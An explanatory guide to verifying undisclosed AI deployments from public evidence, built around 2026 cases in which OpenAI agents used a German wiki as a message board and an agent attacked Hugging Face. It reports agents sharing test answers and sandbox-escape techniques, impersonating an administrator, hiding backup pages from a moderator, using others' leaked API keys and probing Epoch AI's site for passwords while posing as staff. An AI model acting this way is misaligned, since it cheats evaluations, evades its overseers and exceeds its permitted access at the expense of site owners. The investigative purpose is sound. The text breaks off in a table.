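# Verifying undisclosed AI deployments and military AI use from public evidence

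## What outside investigators try to establish, and by what standard

AI companies run models they have not announced, and armed forces use AI in ways they do not describe. Verification from public evidence means trying to establish such use without access to the company's or military's own records. The people who do this work include journalists, academics, human rights investigators, volunteers and the owners of websites that AI systems have visited. Their evidence includes server logs, text that models have posted, weapon wreckage, contracts, leaks and official statements.

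Over six weeks in 2026, AI agents using some 3,700 names posted 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, an obscure German site, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser. The case raises the question of who was running the agents on DSEwiki.

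The posts are traces, things that an AI system or its operator leaves where outsiders can find them. A contract or a circuit board from a crashed drone is also a trace. An artefact is a single preserved trace, such as a text string or serial number, that investigators can compare with others. Attribution is the inference from traces to a model, an operator or a purpose.

Deployment here means any running of a model on real tasks or systems, whether for the public, for selected customers or inside the developer. This is broader than the everyday sense, in which a company "deploys" a model on the day it launches it, and it includes the DSEwiki agents. They were an internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own model, including in training runs and tests that reach the internet. OpenAI has described this kind of use in its account of another incident. In May and June 2026 it began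 training several research models that it did not intend to release, and one of them later drove an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A deployment is undisclosed if its operator has not made it public by the time outsiders look for it. The wiki activity meets this definition because *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks.

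### Five claims that run together

A headline such as "OpenAI agents took over a wiki" packs several claims into one sentence. Taken apart, they are:

- involvement: an AI system took part;
- model: it was one particular model;
- operator: a particular organisation ran it;
- purpose: it ran as a product, as a test or as part of training;
- effect: it changed what happened.

AI involvement is usually the easiest thing to show. Test answers and tips for getting out of a sandbox (a closed computing environment), posted under thousands of names, do not look like the work of human hobbyists. But that evidence does not identify the model. Identifying the model does not identify the operator either, because developers rent their models to customers and anyone can run a model whose files are free to download. An outsider could also prove that OpenAI ran a group of agents without being able to name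 the model, because an unreleased research model may have no public name.

Findings about who operated an AI agent are often weaker than the headlines suggest. Transluce, a research group, studied agent activity on US government websites and found an attempted hack by an agent that appeared to originate from OpenAI. According to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*, Transluce also cautioned that it could not clearly attribute some of the wider activity to the company.

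People who looked at the same DSEwiki posts agreed on who operated the agents but disagreed about what the operator was doing. Ars Technica described the activity as probably an internal test of the agents' hacking abilities. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) described models "being trained by OpenAI" on some sort of web research benchmark. The researchers who found the posts thought the agents were doing a timed exercise in looking things up online, but said they could not tell whether it was part of training or testing.

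A claim that an AI system had an effect is a claim about what would have happened without it, and it needs its own evidence. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites for OpenAI's agents and published the result in October 2026. Its wording, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), is a good model of how to separate claims by their certainty. The foundation confirmed "some activity" by OpenAI agents and "believes" that certain edits came from them. It counted hundreds of thousands of their queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search a large database of facts, and concluded only that this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. That caution is reasonable because Wikimedia has complained of heavy bot traffic since early 2024, as Engadget's *Wikimedia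 links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* notes, so the service was handling other traffic too. A stronger conclusion would require knowing the service's total traffic that day and its capacity.

The five claims depend on one another only loosely. Investigators can be certain that an outage happened without knowing its cause, and an air strike leaves the same crater whether or not software helped choose the target.

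### The working steps

Open-source investigation means establishing facts from publicly available material and recording how the investigator found and checked each item. The term is unrelated to open-source software. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a detailed guide to the method, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It divides the work into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. The phases form a cycle because each discovery suggests new searches.

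Investigators find material by searching, which starts from a written question, and by monitoring, which means returning to the same sources over time. They write down their search terms, the facts they start from and the assumptions they have not yet checked. OHCHR also suggests deciding in advance what would count as incriminating and what as exonerating. This is important in AI cases because anyone looking for machine-written text on the open web will find plenty of it. Before archiving an item, investigators quickly assess whether it is relevant, whether it appears reliable and whether it is likely to disappear.

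Preserving a web page for possible use in court requires, at a minimum, its address, its source code and a dated capture of the full page. It is good practice to add a hash value, a short string computed from the file, so that anyone can later check whether the file has changed. The investigator stores the original untouched and works on copies. Captures matter because pages can disappear, and a site may keep no history from which to rebuild them. Some DSEwiki pages had already gone, and the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

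Investigators verify an item by examining its source, the file itself and its content. They ask who produced the item, what interest that person has, and where it first appeared. OHCHR prefers "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because an item may have passed through private messages before anyone posted it. Investigators also look for signs that the file was altered and read its metadata (embedded details such as creation date and author). Finally, they check whether the content contradicts itself and whether other evidence agrees with it.

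These tests suit photographs, videos and human witnesses better than they suit AI agents. An investigator can judge a person's credibility from years of posts, and can check whether someone describing events in a country seems to be there. An agent may have existed for only an hour, under one of thousands of names, and what it writes about itself may only repeat its instructions. Investigators can still use its self-description as a clue, but they should not treat it as testimony.

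Investigators then put the items in order, map the connections between the people and things involved, and mark the gaps that need further searching. Their written findings should separate public records from their judgement and include contrary evidence.

### How much a clue is worth

Careful handling makes a clue trustworthy without fixing how far it should move anyone's belief. For that there is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In its odds form it reads:

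posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before an investigator sees a clue, and posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

The numbers in this example are invented. Agents appear on a website, and an investigator initially gives a 20% chance to the claim that Company A ran them, so the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The investigator then learns that the agents sign their posts with A's name. If this would happen 60% of the time when A ran them and 10% of the time when someone else did, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, and the probability rises to 60%. If the investigator had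 started at 1%, the same clue would have raised the probability to about 6%.

Most of the work is in estimating how often a clue would appear if the claim were false. Investigators tend to overlook this and ask only how well the clue fits their claim. A clue that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way, however striking it looks.

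An investigator with two clues can multiply their ratios only if the clues are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. If H is the claim and E1 and E2 are the clues, this means that P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H), and that the same holds with "not H" in place of H. Otherwise the investigator must calculate the second ratio given the first clue. Suppose the agents also write "I work for A" in the body of their posts. On its own, this sentence might also have a ratio of 6, and multiplying would give odds of 0.25 × 6 × 6 = 9, or a probability of 90%. But one line in the agents' instructions probably produced both the signature and the sentence. Given the signatures, the sentence might be 95% likely if A ran the agents and 90% likely if someone else did. The ratio is then about 1.06, which raises the probability from 60% to 61%.

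Common origins can also hide inside the words "someone else". Split that group in two, again with invented numbers, and add a clue about web traffic:

| Who ran the agents | Probability before any clue | Chance of signatures with A's name | Chance of traffic from A's browsing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| A customer renting A's model | 20% | 25% | 80% |
| Someone with no access to A's systems | 60% | 5% | 0% |

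Averaged over everyone who is not A, the signatures have a 10% chance and the traffic a 20% chance, so the likelihood ratios are 6 and 4. Multiplying both by the prior odds of 0.25 gives odds of 6, or 86%. Working through the rows instead gives A a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096 and the customer a weight of 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.04, so the odds are 2.4 and the probability is 71%. This is lower because the traffic rules out the stranger but is equally likely under A and A's customer, and the signatures had already made the customer the likelier of the two alternatives to A.

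In practice, investigators rarely have defensible figures like these, and publishing made-up ones would make a finding look more precise than it is. Doing the arithmetic is still useful because they have to name the rival explanations and consider where two clues might share a cause.

### Who confirms a claim, and from what

Sources can share an origin, just as clues can, and OHCHR lists circular reporting among the hazards of online material. Many outlets carried the DSEwiki story after the researchers published, but even a careful article that restates their findings does not add a second observation. Willison, who has technical experience, commented on the case within hours of the story breaking. His interpretation may be valuable, but it was based on the same data.

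Independent confirmation requires a different investigator to examine different evidence. Wikimedia comes close, since it examined activity on its own sites. But it looked for OpenAI's agents because others had already reported them, and it found similar conduct elsewhere, which is weaker confirmation than a second sighting of the DSEwiki posts. The volunteers in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) also built on an earlier report. The further sites they kept finding were new evidence, but the volunteers could have repeated an error in the original attribution.

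Confirmation by the operator is a separate kind of evidence. OpenAI at first said that it could not respond to a report it had not reviewed, and disputed that the activity amounted to hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. It confirmed its role on 5 September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. This is about as good as evidence gets for who operated the agents, since the company holds the records and had little to gain by admitting it. A company's statements are weaker evidence on other points. When OpenAI reports no sign that its agents compromised a government system, it is clearing itself, so a separate check by the system's owner is worth more. The US Education Department carried out such a check after the attempted hack on its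 site and found no impact.

Invited investigators fall between outsiders and operators. After the Hugging Face attack, two staff members of METR, a group that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days without payment. They made their own judgements but depended on OpenAI for access, and their limited scope excluded the earlier incidents from training.

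Armed forces seldom offer even that much. *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) explains that what a military collects is almost always classified, and that officials with strong reasons for caution decide whether to release it. Material that is released may have gaps in its chain of custody, the record of who held an item and when.

Incident databases need the same suspicion when used as a second source. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the DSEwiki takeover to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates its start to May 2023. The correct year is 2026, and AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page gives the date as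 24 May. A third OECD entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), attributes an attack on Hugging Face to the same agents, although Constantin treats the two incidents as separate. All three summaries are labelled "AI generated". A researcher who counted each entry as a separate source would find three different years for the same takeover.

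## Traces that AI agents leave on public websites

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the DSEwiki findings on 4 September 2026, having worked with the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. Their investigation started with the attack on Hugging Face in July. They reasoned that if one group of agents had reached the open internet, others might have done so too and left traces.

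According to their description of the search, which Willison quotes, they asked Kimi K3, a general-purpose AI model, which kinds of website software an agent might manage to post to when its operator meant it only to read. The answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They used a script to probe each category further, and when they asked for specific products, UseModWiki came second among the wikis. DSEwiki appears to run on a version of UseModWiki.

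A search like this finds agents where the searchers expected them, so it cannot show how common such activity is. Finding no agents on a busier site would be weak evidence that none were there, because most site owners don't publish their visitor logs. DSEwiki was unusually easy to investigate because it publishes its logs, including visitors' network addresses. The 25-year-old wiki had also received only 20 edits in the previous decade, so there was little human writing to obscure the agents' posts.

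### What the wiki's history contained

The earliest trace dates from 11 May 2026, when agents tried to edit a different wiki. Willison, who wrote on the day the findings came out, placed these attempts on a UseModWiki test page. A later version of the researchers' account gives the same date but lists the site as publictestwiki.com.

The agents' first successful post on DSEwiki came on 24 May. For the next three weeks they mostly left lists of links that were useful for their tasks, and on 2 June a human moderator noticed and removed some of the clutter. On 16 June activity rose sharply. Agents began messaging one another to ask for answers and pool results, and they made about 13,000 edits in a week. By 19 June the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. An agent posted a warning about this, and backup pages appeared with names starting in ZZZ, which would make them the last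 to be deleted. The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June, after editing the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days. One more burst of activity followed on 1 and 2 July, on another topic.

The researchers found about 18,000 posts, and about 17,000 edits on DSEwiki itself that looked like the agents' work, while many news reports give "over 15,000". All of these counts are incomplete. The researchers could rebuild deleted pages because a wiki stores individual edits separately from the page that visitors see. But DSEwiki stores only edits longer than 64 characters, and another wiki that the agents used has a threshold of 100, so some pages cannot be recovered. The missing edits probably include a disproportionate number of answers to test questions, which were a large part of what the agents were trading and can easily be shorter than 64 characters.

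The researchers also published their data, which let Willison turn it into a searchable database within hours. Their copy leaves out personal information and any traffic they judged to be human, apart from the moderators' deletions. Anyone who reanalyses it relies on their sorting of humans from machines, unless they go back to the wiki's own logs. This hardly matters for the posts, because the site gets two human edits a year. It matters more for page views, where the researchers had to decide which visitors were OpenAI staff.

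### The grounds for naming OpenAI

The agents' names are the most obvious clue. According to Nolan, roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26. This suggests that the agents' instructions or training mentioned OpenAI, which would be natural if OpenAI ran them. But a customer's instructions could also have mentioned OpenAI, a prankster could have wanted the company blamed, or another developer could have trained its model on text from ChatGPT. The names are therefore weak evidence of which model the agents used and who ran them. They are better evidence that the agents were connected, since thousands of names that follow one pattern probably come from one set of instructions.

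There are two more reasons to be careful with the agents' names. First, the same agents tried to pass themselves off as the wiki's administrator, so a name they used doesn't prove who they were. AI Investigations, a website with resources for people who investigate AI incidents, advises investigators to check whether an agent could write to its own record, and on DSEwiki the agents wrote nearly all of it. Second, an investigator who dated the activity from the names could be off by months, because "Mar26" and "Jul3" both fall outside the period when the agents were posting. The researchers think each agent was told it was running on a randomly chosen date.

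Network addresses are harder to fake. When a browser or an agent requests a page, the server needs an address to send it to, and a false address would send the page to somebody else. Visitors can hide their own address by using a relay, but then the relay's address appears in the log. Public registries list the organisation that received each block of addresses, so an investigator can trace a log entry to the owner of a network. The main weakness of this method is that the owner may have rented the machine to someone else.

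The second clue is that 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on DSEwiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computers. OpenAI trains and runs models on Azure, and the researchers say it depends on Azure more than any other developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). That is a reason to suspect OpenAI ahead of its main competitors. But the clue has a serious weakness, because a huge number of companies and universities also rent machines from Azure, and Microsoft sells its Azure customers access to OpenAI's models. On its own, the clue is weak evidence of who the operator was and almost no evidence of which model was used. Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* recounts that the agents allegedly made backup pages through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address, and these may account for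 some of the remaining 250 or so edits.

The third clue is much stronger. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses of ChatGPT-User, the tool its models use to open web pages on demand. In June alone, the researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses, or about 12,700 a day. Ordinary ChatGPT users could account for a few of them, but are unlikely to have made that many on a site that almost nobody reads. The timing is even stronger evidence than the volume. Within minutes of an edit from an Azure address, a request for the same page usually arrived from one of OpenAI's published addresses. Whoever was editing from Azure was apparently working alongside something that read pages through OpenAI's tool. To fake this pattern, an imitator would have had to get OpenAI's own system to open the right page within minutes of an edit, thousands of times.

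The reading traffic is strong evidence that the models were OpenAI's, although it does not show which ones. It is weaker evidence of who operated them, because a customer's agents might browse with the same tool.

The last clue is a set of visits that appear to come from OpenAI employees. From 21 June, 13 IP addresses that had not visited before opened the agents' pages in a way that looked human, and all 13 lie in blocks that the registry lists under "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because the browsing was very similar. This second attribution is much less secure because it rests on similarity alone, yet much of the evidence for employee visits depends on it. For example, the researchers report that 33 employee addresses visited on a single day, but at most 13 of those can be registered to the company, so at least 20 were attributed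 by similarity.

According to the researchers, visits by OpenAI employees began on 21 June and the agents stopped posting the next day, which suggests that someone at OpenAI was able to stop the agents. SiliconANGLE's first report said the employees visited after the posting had stopped. In that case, the visits would show only that OpenAI was interested, as any company might be on finding its name in thousands of posts. Even if the researchers' order is right, the timing could be a coincidence, since a run of tests has to end some time, and the edits of 1 and 2 July do not fit well with a clean shutdown. Still, the agents had been idle on only four days in the previous month, so a long silence starting right after the visits is fairly striking.

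In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues, partly from the visits, that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face. The dates are consistent with this, but the log shows only that people on OpenAI's network opened the pages in June. It doesn't show whether they understood what they were looking at or told anyone inside the company who could decide what to do about it.

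### An internal run or a customer's

The researchers concluded that this was an internal deployment, but acknowledged one main alternative, that an outside customer could have rented machines on Azure and run OpenAI's models on them. They ruled out the possibility that a customer used the cloud computers that come with Codex, OpenAI's programming product. They say customers can't start those machines automatically, and nobody could have run this many agents by hand.

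They gave several reasons for preferring the internal explanation, including the visits by OpenAI staff. But a customer's agents would explain those visits about as well. If OpenAI's abuse team had noticed a customer's agents misbehaving, its staff would also have opened the wiki, and the agents would also have stopped once the company closed the account. The likelihood ratio of the visits and the silence that followed is therefore close to 1 between these two explanations.

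The scale of the activity on DSEwiki is a better argument that an AI company ran the agents. Running agents under thousands of names for six weeks would be unusual and expensive for anyone else. One agent can use several names, so the number of agents may differ. Outsiders do run tests of this general kind. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in July 2026 it found that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. That test was much smaller than the activity on DSEwiki.

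The researchers also pointed to OpenAI's safeguards for outside customers. The agents attempted a form of attack on the wiki's pages and tried to impersonate its administrator, and the safeguards would probably have blocked at least one of these attempts. This isn't certain because such safeguards miss things and some outside testers work with looser ones. The researchers also could not find the agents' tasks in any public collection of tests. This counts against a customer using an off-the-shelf test, though a customer could have written a private one.

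Taken together, the evidence on 4 September made an internal run the considerably more likely explanation, but it did not rule out a large, secretive customer.

The posts describe the tasks in detail, but the purpose of the run was harder to establish. An agent usually got five questions in a row. In one case, it had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, followed by 43 and a half minutes of "downtime" in which it could search and prepare without knowing what came next. It then had as little as 65 seconds for a later question. One first question was about tobacco use in the United States in 1990. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a shared message board was useful to them.

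This activity looks like an artificial exercise built for AI models, which is good evidence that the agents were not part of an ordinary commercial product. It does not show whether the developer was training a model or testing one. In training, the developer uses the model's scores to adjust it, and in testing the developer only records them, but the website receives the same visits either way. Proof that the agents ran in a sandbox would not settle the question, because OpenAI uses sandboxes for both.

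Willison asked how the agents had found this particular wiki, which might settle whether they were being trained or tested. He suggested that training could have built information about the wiki into the model, so that later agents could go there without searching for it. If OpenAI confirmed this, it would point to training, because testing leaves a model unchanged. From outside, it is difficult to tell such an agent from one that found the wiki through a search.

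*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that incident reports based on public data lack an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. On DSEwiki, for example, one agent posted a technique for getting around its restrictions, and 14 minutes later another wrote that the technique had worked. The researchers could read both posts but could not verify the second agent's claim. OpenAI would have the records to check it.

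### What OpenAI confirmed

On the day the findings came out, OpenAI would not say whether the agents were its own, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). Reuters, which had received the findings early, also cited its own sources in passages that Willison quotes. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before and kept it secret. Four people said that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen an internal investigation.

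Readers cannot tell whether the two are among the four, or whether any of them saw these things happen. The claims also became stronger as other outlets repeated them. Nolan writes that executives had pressured OpenAI employees to keep quiet. The passages Willison quotes do not call the sources employees, and they describe resistance to an investigation, not pressure to keep quiet.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied to Gizmodo that the company's lawyers had discouraged anyone from investigating. The statement does not address whether anyone else resisted an investigation or when the company learned of the incident.

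A day later OpenAI published a longer statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. It refers to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites", which rules out an outside customer. The statement says OpenAI had "considered" the incident similar to cases of misalignment, or unintended behaviour by its models, that it had already made public. This probably means the company had examined and classified the incident before the researchers published. That supports Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI already knew, but the statement gives no date.

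The statement does not include the number of posts, the model or a purpose. OpenAI did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). On 9 September, after investigators had found traces on more websites, Reuters reported that OpenAI had still not explained how or why its agents used other people's sites as message boards. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later wrote of a large review of its agents' internet use during training and testing, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. His wording leaves unclear whether the wiki posts came from training or testing.

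Nolan writes that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. EU law gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most serious ones, so the arrival date would help to show when OpenAI began treating the matter as a serious incident.

The acknowledgement also shows that names and network addresses led the researchers to the right company, but one success is not enough to estimate the method's error rate. DSEwiki had public logs and talkative agents, and most sites will provide less evidence.

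### When the website's owner cannot name the visitor

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. It did not know which model was driving the agent or who was operating it, according to Elcomsoft, a company that makes forensic software. Hugging Face had a better view of its own systems than any outsider could have had, but it could support only two of the five claims, AI involvement and an effect on its systems. Support for the other three came five days later, when OpenAI announced that the agent was its own and had been working through an internal test.

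OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part alongside the unreleased research model, a detail that no visitor log could have contained. An outside investigator who had somehow recognised GPT-5.6 Sol would have been wrong to attribute all the traffic to it. Even the outside review by METR (2026) and Redwood Research relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

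In the Hugging Face case the operator was also the developer, but in a case from October 2026 they were different companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, produces FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI. To see how agents would behave when given an impossible job, the research company Trajectory Labs told them to fetch the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist, and never to give up. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the test used 80 agents and ten imaginary problems. Trajectory Labs said that the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model.

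TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes how, on 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private records of FrontierMath results. Epoch noticed and gave the agents a way to write to its staff, which the DSEwiki researchers, who arrived two months late, could not do. In three hours Epoch received 487 messages, and a decoy it had planted on the site received 36,411 requests, or about 200 a minute. This gave Epoch a detailed record of what the agents wanted and how they tried to get it.

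The messages did little to identify the agents. Some agents posed as real Epoch employees, and others as engineers or auditors who needed the data. The agents' names on DSEwiki had pointed to the right company, but the identities claimed here were false, and Epoch could tell only because it knew its own staff. An agent posing as an employee of another company would have been much harder to detect.

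Epoch learned who was responsible because Trajectory Labs read its agents' transcripts, saw what they had done and got in touch the next morning. Epoch has since stressed that it did not independently verify which models took part, and that the identification of Gemini comes from Trajectory Labs. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* includes the same caveat. There is little reason to doubt that Trajectory Labs ran the agents, because it was admitting to its own failure and what it said matched activity that Epoch had already seen. The identification of Gemini is less certain. Trajectory Labs was in a good position to know which model it had used, but Epoch had no evidence to check this against. Punto Informatico reports that Google has been told about the test. Google's records of Trajectory Labs' account could presumably confirm the model, but none of these reports mentions such a confirmation.

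This case resembles the rival explanation for DSEwiki, in which a customer runs many instances of a developer's model for a private test. If Epoch had worked out on its own that the model was Gemini and assumed that the developer was the operator, it would have accused Google.

Trajectory Labs moved its test to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents returned to the real one. Epoch agreed to take part in further experiments from 26 October, and its decoy received more than 65,000 requests before Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November. Because Epoch knew in advance who was sending this later traffic, it has a sample of known origin to compare with the first night's traffic, which most website owners lack. A close match would strengthen the link to Trajectory Labs but would not identify the model, because the model label on the later sample also comes from Trajectory Labs.

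## Matching traces across websites and records

Investigators looking for more sites used the published DSEwiki posts as a seed set, the first confirmed traces in a search. OpenAI soon acknowledged that its agents had written the posts, SiliconANGLE reported.

Within a few hours of the posts' publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was sharing sites that the original findings had not mentioned. Axios reports that he had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for patterns that distinguish one group of agents from others. Here, those patterns were the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused.

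### From a seed set to a graded match

The first step is to choose the seed posts from which to search. A human post included by mistake would lead the search to unrelated people, so a nearly deserted wiki like DSEwiki is a good place to start.

The investigator then collects details that could also appear elsewhere, such as exact strings, invented usernames, obscure questions, times and network addresses. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, compared codes, document numbers and links in the DSEwiki edits with text on other sites, according to Inc. Russia.

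Investigators next search for matching traces with a general search engine, but it may never have indexed the old edits of an obscure wiki, so they also check edit histories, web archives and any usage statistics that a site publishes. DeGraff found one address from the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) written in ten different forms on a school wiki in Massachusetts. The same address appeared in the public click statistics of the University of Toronto's link shortener. He also found a Polish text forum that listed six ways to download two US budget documents, and a wiki about games that linked to the same two files.

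The forum held almost 120 messages from May and June about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents posted most of them on 16 June, the day activity on DSEwiki jumped. The agents handed tasks to one another in wording that resembled thousands of DSEwiki edits.

Matches like these form chains. The file and folder numbers of the budget documents connect the forum to the games wiki, but they don't by themselves connect either site to DSEwiki. If the wording of the Iowa messages were the only connection to DSEwiki, any doubt about that match would apply to both sites' links to DSEwiki.

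The last step is to grade each match. A strong match contains at least one artefact that an unrelated person would have had no reason to produce, and someone other than the poster can date the page to the months when the agents were active. A page that matches only in topic and week is a lead. Many pages fall between these grades because they contain several modest clues, and their grade depends on whether those clues are independent of each other.

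The grade applies to the claim that the same group of agents wrote both pages. If they did, what investigators know about who ran the agents on the first site also holds for the second. If the match is weak, that knowledge is only weak evidence about who ran the agents on the second site.

### How unlikely a chance match is

The artefacts differ enormously in how easily an unrelated person could have produced them. This table runs from the least likely chance match to the most likely:

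| Artefact | Example | How an unrelated person could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Long random-looking string | Compressed data that agents split across several DSEwiki pages | Only by copying it |
| Invented username | OAIResearchMar26 | By copying it, or by using the same naming pattern |
| Set of obscure links | The same two US budget documents | By working on the same documents |
| Obscure question | Cancer prevalence in Iowa | By having a professional interest in it |
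| Time of posting | 16 June 2026 | By posting on that day |
| Network address | A machine on Microsoft Azure | By renting a machine there |

The same random string will almost never appear in two places by chance. A string of 12 characters, each drawn at random from 64 possibilities, has 64¹² or about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible values. An investigator who compares one such string with a trillion others should expect about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance matches. An exact match therefore means that someone copied the string or that both copies have the same source.

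This calculation does not work for a document number, however long, because people who link to a document do not choose its number at random. The strength of a match depends on how many unrelated people had a reason to link to that document, and a budget analyst, for example, might well have linked to it.

Access keys are harder to use as evidence of a connection between two sites, because a key is a random string issued to one user but other people can get hold of it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports that agents used other people's keys to query a public FBI database of crime statistics. Someone had left one of these keys exposed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where others could also have found it. DeGraff came across a key in the click statistics of Vanderbilt University's link shortener and reported it to the FBI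 and the university without testing it. This was sensible, since comparing a key with another copy doesn't require logging in.

A larger search also produces more chance matches. If an artefact appears by chance on one page in 100,000, a search of a million pages will find it on about ten pages that have nothing to do with the agents.

### Two clues from one link

An example with invented figures shows how much a shared origin can change a grade. Suppose the agents wrote one in every 1,000 pages on a text-sharing site, so the prior odds that they wrote any given page are about 0.001. An investigator finds a page with a file number and a folder number from the seed set. Each number is 50 times as likely to appear on one of the agents' pages as on anyone else's, a likelihood ratio of 50.

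The page dates from the week that began on 16 June. The agents made about 13,000 of their 17,000 DSEwiki edits, or 76%, in that week. An unrelated page posted at a random time during the year would have a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2%, of falling in the same week. The ratio of these two probabilities is roughly 40, assuming the agents kept to the same timetable on both sites.

If all three clues were independent, the odds would be:

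0.001 × 50 × 50 × 40 = 100

That is a probability of 99%. But the file number and the folder number are parts of the same web address, and anyone who pasted the link would have copied both. Once the investigator has seen the file number, the folder number is certain to be there whoever wrote the page, so its ratio is 1. The odds are then:

0.001 × 50 × 40 = 2

The probability is now 67%, so about a third of the matches on a list of such pages would be false. The probability would fall further if the document had been in the news that week, because unrelated people would have been more likely to link to it at the same time as the agents.

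### False matches

A matching page is very weak evidence if it first appeared after the researchers published the DSEwiki posts on 4 September, because people could then quote or imitate the posts and programs could copy them to other sites. The page's date has to come from a record that the poster could not alter, such as a wiki's edit log or a web archive's capture. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a report by the forensics company Asymmetric Security, discusses web requests, several of which survive in the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt with timestamps from April and June.

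An early date doesn't rule out copying, because DSEwiki was open to everyone while the agents were using it. Another company's agents could have read the posts, or a program could have collected them for a mirror site. New messages that use a few of the same rare strings are better evidence that the agents were there than a page that repeats whole DSEwiki posts word for word, which may be a copy.

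People were faking AI agent activity before DSEwiki became known. In early 2026, screenshots circulated from Moltbook, a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents. ETV Bharat's *The Curious Case Of 'AI-Only' Social Platform Moltbook* (2026) describes a preprint, *The Moltbook Illusion*, which found that posting followed human waking hours and concluded that many of the most prominent "agents" were people posing as AI. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He linked two to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

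Posting times are a useful check on whether posts are automated, since software can post at any hour. They are not proof, because a person can schedule posts for the night and a company may start its test runs during office hours.

An AI search tool told to find more sites that the agents used tends to return some, and it may present a loose resemblance as a match. Someone has to open each page and compare the text. Investigators can also estimate how many matches are false by searching for decoys, strings that resemble the agents' but that the agents never used. If 200 real strings lead the tool to 40 candidate sites and 200 decoys lead it to 10, then about 10 of the original 40 are probably false.

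### Why the investigators' counts differ

On 9 September 2026 Reuters reported on six sets of findings. Investigators had posted three on social media and shared the other three privately. Reuters attributed three of the six to DeGraff, Sydney Von Arx's group (the original DSEwiki researchers) and CivAI, a California nonprofit. Axios gave a figure for Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat platform Discord that includes Wiedermann-Möller.

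| Investigators | Number of sites | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
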